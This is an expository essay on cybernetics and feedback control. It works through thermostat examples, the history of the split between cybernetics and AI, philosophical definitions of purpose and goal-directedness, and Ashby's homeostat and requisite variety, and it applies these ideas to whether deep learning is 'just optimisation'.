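# Cybernetic and control-loop accounts of intelligence, and what they say about modern machine learning

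## Feedback loops, optimisation and the claim about deep learning

Cybernetics is the study of systems in which the results of an action return as input and alter the next action. The usual example is a helmsman who sees the ship drift off course and turns the wheel to correct it, and the name comes from the Greek word for steersman. In the 1940s a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists proposed that this process, called feedback, explains goal-directed behaviour in both animals and machines.

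Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is usually described as what mathematicians call optimisation. A computer adjusts the numbers inside a large network until the network's outputs fit a set of examples as closely as possible. Some people say that a deep-learning system is only an optimisation solver, or only a control loop like a thermostat's, and is therefore not intelligent. The terms in that claim have exact meanings, and the example of a heated room can introduce most of them.

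### A thermostat in numbers

Let T(t) be the temperature of a room at step t, and let one step last a few minutes. The room follows the rule

T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.1(Tout − T(t)) + u(t)

where Tout is the temperature outside and u(t) is the heat that the heater adds, in degrees per step. The middle term is the leak through the walls, a tenth of the difference between outside and inside. A sensor reads T. The reference value, the temperature at which the loop should hold the room, is 20 degrees, and the error is the difference 20 − T. The controller turns the error into an action by the rule u = 0.4(20 − T). The number 0.4 is the gain: how much heat the controller orders for each degree of error. Cold air outside is the disturbance, the influence that would move the room's temperature if the heater did nothing.

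Start with the room at 10 degrees and the air outside at 0. The error is 10, so the heater adds 4 degrees while the walls lose 1, and the room reaches 13. The next steps bring it to 14.5 and 15.25, and it closes in on 16. This is negative feedback, which Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes as a circle: an action has an effect, the mechanism measures how far the effect lies from the goal, and the next action is a correction that shrinks the distance. (Many household thermostats are cruder and only switch the heater on or off. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, point out that on/off control does well while the error is large and oscillates when it is small, which is the reason for making the action proportional to the error.)

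A heater fixed at 1.6 units would also hold this room at 16 degrees without a sensor, but only while the outside temperature stays the same. If the outside temperature drops by 10 degrees to −10, the room with the fixed heater also cools by 10 degrees, to 6. With feedback, the room cools to 15, then 14.5, and settles at 14, because the heater's output rises as the error grows. The room therefore cools by only a fifth of the outside drop. In a control textbook from Pearson, control is closed-loop if the controller uses a measurement of the output it controls to compute its action, and open-loop if it doesn't use that measurement.

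Still, the room never reaches the reference value of 20. The course notes *Feedback and P-control* explain why with a drone whose thrust is proportional to its error in altitude. If the drone reached the right height, its error and thrust would both be zero, and it would drop. The heater likewise needs some error to produce any heat, so the room settles at the temperature where the remaining error produces just enough heat to replace what leaks out.

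Raising the gain shrinks the offset, but too high a gain makes the temperature unstable. For a gain K, each step multiplies the room's distance from its settling temperature by 0.9 − K. At K = 0.4 the distance halves every step. At K = 1.5 the multiplier is −0.6, so the room overshoots in alternating directions by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. At K = 2 the multiplier is −1.1, so the error oscillates and grows, and a deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.33 (assuming the heater can also cool). Freeman and Chen (2023), in *General solutions to first-order DT system, stability and convergence*, derive the general rule that the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1 for the system to be stable, which means the gain in this room must stay below 1.9. With 0 degrees outside, the offset is 2/(K + 0.1), so no stable gain brings the room within a degree of its reference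 value. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, show the same trade-off in a slower, three-stage process, which misses its target by 50%, 33% and 17% at gains of 1, 2 and 5, oscillates more at each increase, and becomes unstable at 8.

The standard fix is to add a second term that responds to accumulated error. Suppose the heater delivers 0.4 times the present error plus 0.1 times the sum of all earlier errors. If this term switches on while the room sits at 16, the sum and the heat both rise, and after about ten steps the room reaches 20. It overshoots by less than 0.2 of a degree and settles. The error is then zero, so the proportional term contributes nothing, and the accumulated sum supplies the 2 units of heat needed to offset the leak. If it is −10 outside, the sum grows until it supplies 3 units. Åström and Murray give a short proof that the second term always eliminates the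 steady error if the system comes to rest, because a constant nonzero error would keep changing the sum, and the control action with it. The proof doesn't depend on the details of the room. MIT's *Integral Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the term usually makes the system somewhat less stable.

One could also reach 20 degrees by measuring the outside temperature, calculating the leak and supplying exactly 2 units of heat. But if the walls leak 0.12 of the difference per step instead of 0.1, the room settles at 16.7 degrees and nothing corrects it. Using the accumulated error compensates for not knowing the leak rate exactly, which is a large part of why engineers rely on it. Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% used some version of this feedback scheme, with an optional third term for the rate at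 which the error changes.

### From cybernetics to "artificial intelligence"

Oscillation like that of the room at high gain helped give rise to the field. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a device to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. According to Asaro, it never worked very well, but the work persuaded them that feedback was fundamental to any self-regulating mechanism. If nerves and muscles also used feedback, they should sometimes fail the way a badly tuned controller does. In the magazine article *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled asking the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether such a failure was known. Rosenblueth named purpose tremor, a disorder in which the hand swings back and forth as the patient reaches for something. Wiener took the reply as confirmation, and experiments on feedback in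 the muscles of cats followed. In 1943 the three men had already published a definition of purpose as behaviour that a system corrects using its error.

Between 1946 and 1953 the Macy conferences, under the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, presented these ideas to anthropologists, psychologists and mathematicians. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) named the field and defined its scope as control and communication "in the animal and the machine". W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, supplied much of its theory. He wrote in the preface to his *Introduction to Cybernetics* that his aim throughout was to find the principles for restoring normal function to sick human patients, whom he described as organisms of "fearful complexity".

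Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, citing the Oxford English Dictionary, traces the name to a grant application that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote in the summer of 1955 for a two-month study at Dartmouth College. Histories usually treat the study, held in 1956, as the founding of the field. In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy later wrote that one reason for the name was to escape association with cybernetics. Its concentration on analog feedback "seemed misguided" to him, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. McCarthy believed the way to machine intelligence was to program computers, and he said that Wiener, Ashby and McCulloch had not thought in those terms.

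Artificial intelligence did not separate cleanly from cybernetics. Piero Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial* calls the Dartmouth meeting a reaction against cybernetics. That fits McCarthy's motive, but the cyberneticians Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow all attended, though Wiener did not. For some decades afterwards, programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules dominated the new field, and neural networks, which McCulloch had helped to invent, fell out of favour before eventually returning. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher, remarks in a passage reprinted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics* that Wiener's agenda, which included statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, now dominates under McCarthy's terminology.

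This history makes it natural to describe modern systems in cybernetic terms, but does little to show that the description is informative. The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubted that it usually is. In his notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), he wrote that control works by quite different mechanisms in animals, machines and societies, that the similarities lie only at the very general level of "feedback", and that animals also have control without feedback. In 2021 he softened one part of this, having decided that he had been too optimistic in assuming that everyone who needed the idea of a working feedback channel had already absorbed it. That change doesn't affect his objection that the similarities are very general. Saying that a network "involves feedback" explains little unless one also names the variable, the reference value and the action.

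### The vocabulary of machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and large networks have billions of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits an example. For a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word), the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69.

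Training is the search for weights that make the average loss over a large set of examples small:

minimise over w: (1/N) Σ loss(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)

Here xₙ is an input, yₙ the output that the example contains, f the network and w its weights. An optimisation solver is any procedure that searches for the values that minimise or maximise an objective like this one. The usual solver in deep learning, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so it already somewhat resembles feedback. Inference means running the network on new inputs after training, with the weights fixed. A chatbot's conversation is inference, so its replies ordinarily don't change the weights.

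A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The term is from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, but control theory uses the same concept. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes the control loop as an observation, an input to the system, and a "policy or feedback law" that maps the observation to the input. The thermostat's rule u = 0.4(20 − T) is a policy, and so is a trained network that receives a camera image and returns a steering angle.

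A language-model agent is a language model run repeatedly, with tools whose results return to its input. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the stages as planning, calling a tool, observing the result, updating the agent's state and deciding what to do next. For example, if someone asks an agent to repair a program, the model writes an edit, other software runs the program's tests, and the error messages become part of the text from which the model produces its next edit. None of this requires changing the model's weights.

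### Three readings of one claim

"Deep learning is just optimisation" and "an AI system is just a control loop" together make at least three claims about different things, though they sound like a single dismissive remark. Each claim would need different evidence to settle it.

On the first reading, training is optimisation. This is close to true by definition, given the formula above, and it concerns the process that produced the network. Cybernetic terms can describe the same process. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, treats this method as a control loop, with the model as the system under control, human feedback as the signal and the learning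 algorithm as the controller. This loop is also part of training, and has usually stopped by the time a customer types a question.

The second reading is that the trained network itself solves optimisation problems, meaning that while it runs with fixed weights, something inside it searches for values that minimise or maximise an objective. This doesn't follow from the first reading, because an optimiser can produce something that doesn't optimise. An engineer may use an optimisation program to choose the shape of a bridge, for example, but the bridge itself optimises nothing. The second reading doesn't require the first either, since a car's route planner searches for a shortest path on every trip and nobody trained it. Only evidence about what happens inside the network can show whether the second reading is true.

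On the third reading, the deployed system is a control loop. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) makes this claim explicitly about agents built on large general-purpose models, and counts each action and the result that comes back as one turn of the loop. The system here includes the model, its tools and its surroundings. A network that labels one photograph and stops has no loop of this kind, however it was trained. The coding agent may well have one, with the test results as the sensed variable and a clean run as the reference value.

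None of the three is yet a claim about intelligence. To conclude "therefore it is not intelligent" requires the further premise that nothing which optimises, or nothing which controls by feedback, can be intelligent. People who accept much the same description disagree about that premise. Filip Piekniewski's blog post *The Atom of Intelligence* (2023) describes the first unit of intelligence as a set of control loops good enough to keep an early organism alive in a complex environment. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) criticises existing models for being open-loop, and so unable to learn and improve by themselves. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the complaint that these models are only a feedback loop.

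In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) argues that optimisation methods based on weights cannot yield a true artificial cognition because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains on a new one. He claims to prove that every such method must suffer from it when it moves to a new problem. The proof wrongly assumes that two different settings of the weights, fitted to two different problems, must disagree on every input. For example, suppose the model y = ax + bx² is trained first to return 1 for x = 1, which a = 1, b = 0 achieves, and then to return 4 for x = 2. The setting a = 0, b = 1 solves the second problem and still returns 1 for x = 1, so the model has forgotten nothing. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from the first setting, would instead arrive at a = 1.2, b = 0.4 and return 1.6 for x = 1. Forgetting is therefore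 a real hazard of the usual training procedure, but optimisation does not make it inevitable.

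## Purpose defined as behaviour corrected by error

Scientists of the 1940s had reason to distrust the word "purpose", because teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to keep the word without the backward causation. They treated purpose as a feature of behaviour that an observer can find in an animal or a machine, and set the question of causes aside.

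Their method considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not how it works inside. They define "behaviour" as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. That definition covers nearly everything, so they narrow it in steps.

### The classification of 1943

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone is passive. More surprisingly, a soaring bird is passive too, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this classification.

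Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no such goal. A clock serves its designer's purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun can also fire at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to what it does. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is intrinsically purposeful.

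Rosenblueth and colleagues based their evidence that purpose is real on voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract, how far or in what order. This is an odd basis for a method that looks only at inputs and outputs, since awareness of acting voluntarily is neither. They also conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept too useful to give up.

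They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it as it happens. The paper is about negative feedback, though engineers also use "feedback" for an amplifier's output returning to its input and adding to it. A torpedo that follows its target has negative feedback, so it is closed-loop in the terms used for the heated room. A snake's strike at a frog is open-loop, because it is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

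Continuous feedback works better when the target moves, but it can also make errors grow. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and overshoot further, as the room did at a gain of 2. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this with purpose tremor, in which a patient with a damaged cerebellum spills a glass of water because the hand's swings grow as it nears the mouth. Based on this resemblance, the paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

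The last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, with no sign that it extrapolates the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat predicts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must also predict the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. The anti-aircraft predictor had this kind of task because it had to allow for the time a shell took to arrive, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

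"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that both the senses and the nervous system limit an animal's ability to predict. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because it can judge only distance by smell. The paper considers it likely that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and suggests that this may be part of the gap between humans and other mammals. It offers no experiment to support this. It also acknowledges that each division in its classification of behaviour picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and that other classifications were possible.

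### Does all purpose need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. But in the same passage they described a class of purposeful behaviour without it, and gave a snake's strike as an example.

They made the general claim because some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behaviour. The snake gets such a signal when it sees the frog before striking, but this doesn't reconcile the two statements. They had defined feedback as control by the margin of error, and the snake uses the earlier sighting only to aim, with no further report during the strike. A snake that misses and strikes again does correct an error, so a series of strikes may be closed-loop although each strike is open-loop.

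Another of their examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, cannot be defended in this way. Only the person who set the machine saw the light, and no signal from the goal reaches the machine itself. It is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun, which they had said has no purpose of its own.

The simplest consistent version of the theory drops the class of purposeful behaviour without feedback and counts behaviour as purposeful only if error corrects it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow came close to this by reserving the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. Under this definition, a single strike by a snake has no purpose unless one looks at a longer stretch of its behaviour.

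### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definitions themselves in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) and in his further exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener. His argument has four main steps.

1. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move.
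2. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper uses once and never defines. In its ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.
3. Almost any outcome would then qualify as a goal, and an observer who wants to single out one of them for a machine has to bring in human purposes tacitly.
4. The notion of purpose is therefore superfluous. As *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) sums up the contention, ordinary efficient causes, meaning earlier events that produce later ones, explain the same phenomena adequately.

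The first step causes few problems. A boulder beside a river may "behave", but it supplies no energy, so it is ruled out before the question of purpose arises. The second and third steps cause more serious problems. Suppose a clock runs down at the moment a train leaves the station. The spring supplied the energy, and the clock's final condition correlates in time with another event, so the wording allows an observer to call the train's departure the clock's goal.

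The fourth step doesn't follow so easily. Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that teleology in their sense is compatible with determinism, so they were not offering purpose as an alternative to ordinary causes. The causes that acted on a torpedo during one run explain the path it took. If we say that it seeks its target, we also describe what it would have done if the target had turned the other way. A complete causal account of the mechanism would include this too, but stating the goal conveys it in a few words.

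Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in October of the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They listed their critic's targets, including the definition of behaviour, the word "correlation" and the claim that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper he was criticising. Their main example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, is a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

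They also denied that a machine's purpose is whatever its designer intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their case of a weapon whose organisation directs it to kill innocent victims, against its designer's wishes. This partly answers the third step, because if a machine's goal can differ from its designer's, the observer must find that goal somewhere other than in the designer's mind.

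They also complained that their critic had offered no account of purpose of his own. In a rejoinder, he accepted this and proposed one based on desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold. This account fits people well but is of little use for a torpedo unless one has already decided whether torpedoes have beliefs.

### Goals that do not exist, and several that fit

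The car example favours the 1943 definition because the man is actually on the road. But a captain might search for a nonexistent island marked on an old chart. The search is clearly purposeful, yet it fails both parts of the definition, because the captain can never reach a definite correlation with the island and no signal from it can correct the ship's course.

The thermostat example suggests that the mistake was to treat a goal as an outside object that sends signals. The thermostat's reference value, 20 degrees, is a number that the controller already holds. A robot searching for a red ball can work the same way. It compares each camera image with a stored description and keeps moving until one matches. The robot has a goal even if there is no ball, because the description exists.

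Tugby mentions a similar proposal, that an internal representation determines a system's goal even if the system never reaches it. He objects that simple systems can hardly have representations in a literal sense. For a thermostat, the setting on a dial may be enough, whether or not it counts as a representation. But identifying the goal this way requires looking inside the machine, which the 1943 method had ruled out.

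Failure also makes it hard to tell which goal a system has. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits other goals. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle which goal it has. The cat would presumably pounce, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it doesn't follow that the cat is crouching there to get cream.

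The remedy can also miss a real goal. In one of Tugby's cases, a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse came out. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and never catch it. Holding the cat's psychological state fixed repairs the test for this case, but the test still fails for a bird of prey that systematically wounds its victims when its goal is to kill them. Everything the bird does or would do suggests that it aims to wound.

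Adding that the bird would kill its prey if no obstacle prevented it requires a definition of "obstacle". Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the bird from killing its prey, the claim is only that the bird would kill its prey unless something stopped it. Tugby takes such difficulties as a reason to explore the view that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do and does not reduce to it.

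The heated room supports part of this with numbers. Compare its rule, u = 0.4(20 − T), with that of a second controller, which has a reference value of 16 and a constant background heat of 1.6 units:

u = 1.6 + 0.4(16 − T)

Both rules simplify to u = 8 − 0.4T, so the two controllers deliver the same heat at every temperature. When it is 0 degrees outside, both rooms settle at 16 degrees. The first controller misses its goal by 4 degrees and the second reaches its goal, yet no one could tell them apart by observing their inputs and outputs.

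If each controller also responds to its accumulated error, however, the first room climbs to 20 while the second stays at 16. An observer can therefore infer a loop's reference value from its behaviour when the loop reliably removes its error, but may not be able to when it falls short. The bird and the cerebellar patient fall short in the same way.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers tried to define goal-directedness without the vague phrase "may be interpreted" and without requiring a goal object. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 were among the main figures. Tugby states the two conditions that this tradition relies on:

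- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- **Persistence:** if a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon meets both conditions. It can start from anywhere in a field, and it changes its flight when the prey moves. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* reports Sommerhoff's own example of a rat that has learned the way through a maze to a box of food. If someone floods the maze, the rat swims to the box, although it learned the route without swimming.

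These conditions handle several of the earlier cases better than the 1943 definition. If someone moves a clock's hands forward by an hour, the clock stays an hour fast, so it does not persist towards the right time. An aimed gun doesn't compensate for a knock to the barrel. A snake can strike from many positions, which gives it some plasticity, but it cannot correct a strike in progress. The conditions also allow for degrees, since one system may compensate for a wider range of disturbances than another. Formal measures of goal pursuit build on this.

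### The marble and the thermostat

A marble in a bowl meets both conditions too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone flicks it away. But hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* quotes Nagel's admission that without a further condition nearly all processes would count as goal-directed, and the concept would be superfluous.

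The marble and the room cannot be told apart by their trajectories. In oil of the right thickness, the marble's distance from the bottom halves at every step. With a gain of 0.4, so does the room's distance from its settling temperature, and the equation x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) describes both distances. Even with the heater off, the room behaves like the marble, since it "persists" in cooling to the outdoor temperature.

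Bringing back the energy condition of 1943 would exclude the marble and keep the thermostat, because the marble uses only the energy that someone gave it by moving it up the side, while the heater uses its own supply. But the condition would also exclude a soaring bird that steers towards its prey without flapping. And it would admit one of Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, which has a steel bob that swings over a battery-powered electromagnet, even though the battery doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

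Another idea is to require that the system overcome a steady push. The marble fails this test, because in a constant wind it comes to rest partway up the side and stays there. A thermostat that responds to accumulated error passes, as long as the heater has power to spare, but the simple proportional thermostat fails. The condition would therefore exclude a device that the defender wanted to include.

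Nagel added the condition that the parts of a goal-directed system depend on each other only because of how they are connected. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, two metal balls spin on arms, and as the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Likewise, if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, a cold room no longer ensures a hot heater. Nagel thought the marble does not meet this condition, because the laws of nature already tie the force that restores it to the force that displaced it.

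Bedau replies that one can take the marble's system apart as well. If someone shatters the bowl, displacing the marble no longer produces a force that returns it, so this dependence also came from the arrangement of the parts. He also considers several other versions of the condition. Requiring two independent restoring forces would still count a pendulum with a magnet beneath it as goal-directed. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the system that keeps mammalian blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys, which remove water, and the muscles, which release it, respond separately to the concentration. He concludes that no amount of added complexity turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system.

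That conclusion is convincing about complexity, but a defender can set a more specific condition, that one part of the system must measure the error and a different part must act on the measurement. The measurement can then be false. Holding a match under the thermostat's sensor shuts off the heater in a cold room, and holding the governor's arms apart slows the engine even if it was not running too fast. This cannot happen to the marble, because its displacement acts on it directly, without being measured. Bedau's pendulums also fail this condition, because none of them has a part that measures how far the bob is from rest.

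This definition is close to that of a control loop, and it has two drawbacks. It is a condition on the mechanism, so purpose can't be recognised from behaviour alone. It also makes a household thermostat goal-directed. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have welcomed that, but anyone who finds it absurd would need to add a different kind of condition.

Bedau argues that the marble lacks value, because its return to the bottom does nobody any good. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance by means of an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The physics is the same, but the marble's movement now benefits the creature, and it seems natural to say that the organ has a function. On this view a thermostat qualifies because it serves the people in the house. The weapon that kills the wrong people is harder to fit in, since it pursues its victims as steadily as any other guided weapon and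 its success may benefit no one. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects to the whole approach because a goal must originate in an agent. This raises the question of whose goal the 20 degrees is, since the householder chose the temperature but the thermostat corrects the error.

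## Adaptation and the variety a regulator needs

Whoever installed the thermostat chose the gain as well as the 20-degree setting, and connected the heater so that a cold room gets heat. If the heater were connected in reverse, the controller would follow the rule u = −0.4(20 − T). With 0 degrees outside and a heater that can also cool, a room that starts at 20 degrees would then go to 18, 15.4, 12.0 and 7.6, because the controller would cool the room harder as it got colder. The reference value and the measurement would both be correct, but an ordinary thermostat cannot change its rule.

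Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how a machine could correct such a fault by itself. His main example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. At first it may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where it is warm and unhurt. Natural selection can explain an inborn reflex such as coughing, but Ashby wanted a mechanism for behaviour that changes, usually for the better, within one animal's life.

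### Essential variables and a second loop

Ashby defined "better" in terms of essential variables, the ones that matter most for survival in a given species. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it falls too low, adrenaline makes the liver release more glucose, and appetite increases. When it rises too high, insulin makes the liver take up glucose, and the kidneys excrete some.

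The definition needs no goal object, so it avoids the problem that the nonexistent island posed for the 1943 account of purpose. It has trouble, however, with the parent bird that dies drawing a predator away from the nest. Ashby's 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* offers an answer by treating the gene-pattern, rather than the individual organism, as what survives over the ages. But the variables to be kept within limits are then no longer the bird's blood pressure and glucose.

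Glucose control is inborn. To explain learning, Ashby added a second loop. In the first loop, the organism senses its surroundings and acts on them according to a rule. The second loop changes that rule when an essential variable strays too far. Ashby called a system with this double feedback, as Di Paolo (2006) describes it, ultrastable. In his version, the rule changes abruptly and stays constant between changes.

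Suppose the miswired room has a second mechanism that draws a new gain at random from a list whenever the temperature is below 10 or above 30 degrees, and keeps each gain for at least five steps. It first draws at 7.6 degrees. If it draws another negative gain, the room keeps getting colder and the mechanism draws again. If it draws 0.4, the room warms towards 16 degrees and the drawing stops. The mechanism can find a gain that keeps the room within these limits without any information that someone reversed the wires.

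The mechanism also stops at the first gain that keeps the room within the limits. With a gain of 0.15, the room would settle at 12 degrees and stay there. The limits that trigger a change must lie well inside those beyond which damage occurs. If the pipes freeze at 0 degrees, a trigger at 10 may be too late. If the first draw is −0.4 again, the room goes from 7.6 degrees to 1.9 and then to −5.5, and the pipes freeze before the five steps are up.

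### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the principle. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' deviations from their central positions represent the essential variables. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation. These currents help move the other magnets, so any movement feeds back to the unit that started it. The settings on the connections determine how strongly each current acts and in which direction. With some combinations of settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they swing away faster and faster.

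When a magnet reaches about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotating switch in that unit moves to its next position, which changes the unit's settings. Each switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took their values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

In the simplest trial, a single unit acted on itself. When Ashby reversed the connection, the magnet swung away from its stable position, and the first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the first unit's effect on the second by hand, and the machine settled only after its switch had reversed the second unit's effect on the first.

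In the most interesting trial, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more. The new settings worked only with the fibre in place, so the machine had adapted to particular surroundings rather than becoming more stable in general.

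Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose ailerons someone has connected in reverse. The ordinary pilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep doing so to the end. An ultrastable pilot would do the same only until the roll passed a limit, and would then try other settings. (This helps the passengers only if it hits on a suitable one before the plane crashes.)

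Ashby went further and argued that living organisms must be ultrastable. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, some variable must have held one value throughout the first day and another throughout the next morning. This inference is sound for behaviour that switches between two regular forms, but we can learn little from it about a skill that improves slightly with every attempt. Ashby could also conclude that the switch was blind only by adding a postulate, that the organism learns by trial and error and that each new trial is merely different from the last, not better.

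One of Ashby's own examples fits his postulate poorly. The biologist H. S. Jennings put carmine grains into the water around *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. The animal first bends aside, then briefly reverses the current that carries the grains to its mouth, then contracts into the tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. Ashby took this as an example of ultrastability. But Jennings reported that the reactions usually come in the same order, mildest first, which random switching would not produce. An inherited sequence of responses would explain the behavior at least as well.

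### Why adaptation has to accumulate

Ultrastability saves the designer a great deal of work. Ashby estimated that a designer must correctly adjust at least a thousand parameters to make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, but needs to specify only about six things for an ultrastable one. The ultrastable machine, however, has to spend time on trials.

In the trials with one and two units, the homeostat needed at most a few moves, so workable settings must have been common. Suppose instead that only one position in 25 suits each unit, and that nothing improves until every unit is right. Four units then have 390,625 combinations, and trying them all at one per second takes four and a half days. Ten units have about 95 trillion combinations, and the same search takes three million years. But if each unit could keep the right position once it found it, ten units would need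 at most 250 trials, or about four minutes.

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares searching over whole combinations with searching one component at a time. If there are n components with k possibilities each, the first method has kⁿ states to examine and the second has only kn. A thousand components with a hundred possibilities each give 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to search at any conceivable speed. Searching one component at a time takes 100,000 selections, which at one per second is little more than a day.

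The homeostat cannot use the quick method because each of its units acts on all the others. A unit keeps its setting while its magnet is steady, but a change in another unit can push the magnet past 45 degrees, and the first unit then loses a setting that was working.

Ashby's answer was that a large system must be able to adapt in one part without upsetting existing adaptations in others. This requires the parts to be independent some of the time. The later chapters of *Design for a Brain* therefore cover what he called part-functions, variables that stay constant at some times and change at others. While such a variable is constant, it transmits no change, so the parts it connects are temporarily separate. In the 1956 paper, Ashby argued that this breaks a large problem into a series of smaller, temporary ones. He thought such variables were common in social and economic systems, though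 he admitted nobody had adequately explored the question. Catastrophic forgetting can happen without this separation, because training on a new task changes weights that an old task still depends on.

Ashby pointed out that if a quantity varies continuously with the settings, a search can often move directly towards its maximum without testing every combination. Gradient descent uses continuity in this way, so the number of possible weight settings is a poor guide to how long a network takes to train.

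### The law of requisite variety

However a system finds its responses, it must have enough of them. Suppose nine different disturbances would warm a room by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 degrees, and a regulator has three responses, which cool the room by 0, 3 or 6 degrees. The regulator detects the disturbance before it responds. If the disturbance would warm the room by 1 to 3 degrees, the regulator does nothing. For 4 to 6 degrees it cools the room by 3, and for 7 to 9 it cools it by 6. The room always ends up 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, so the regulator has reduced nine possible outcomes to three.

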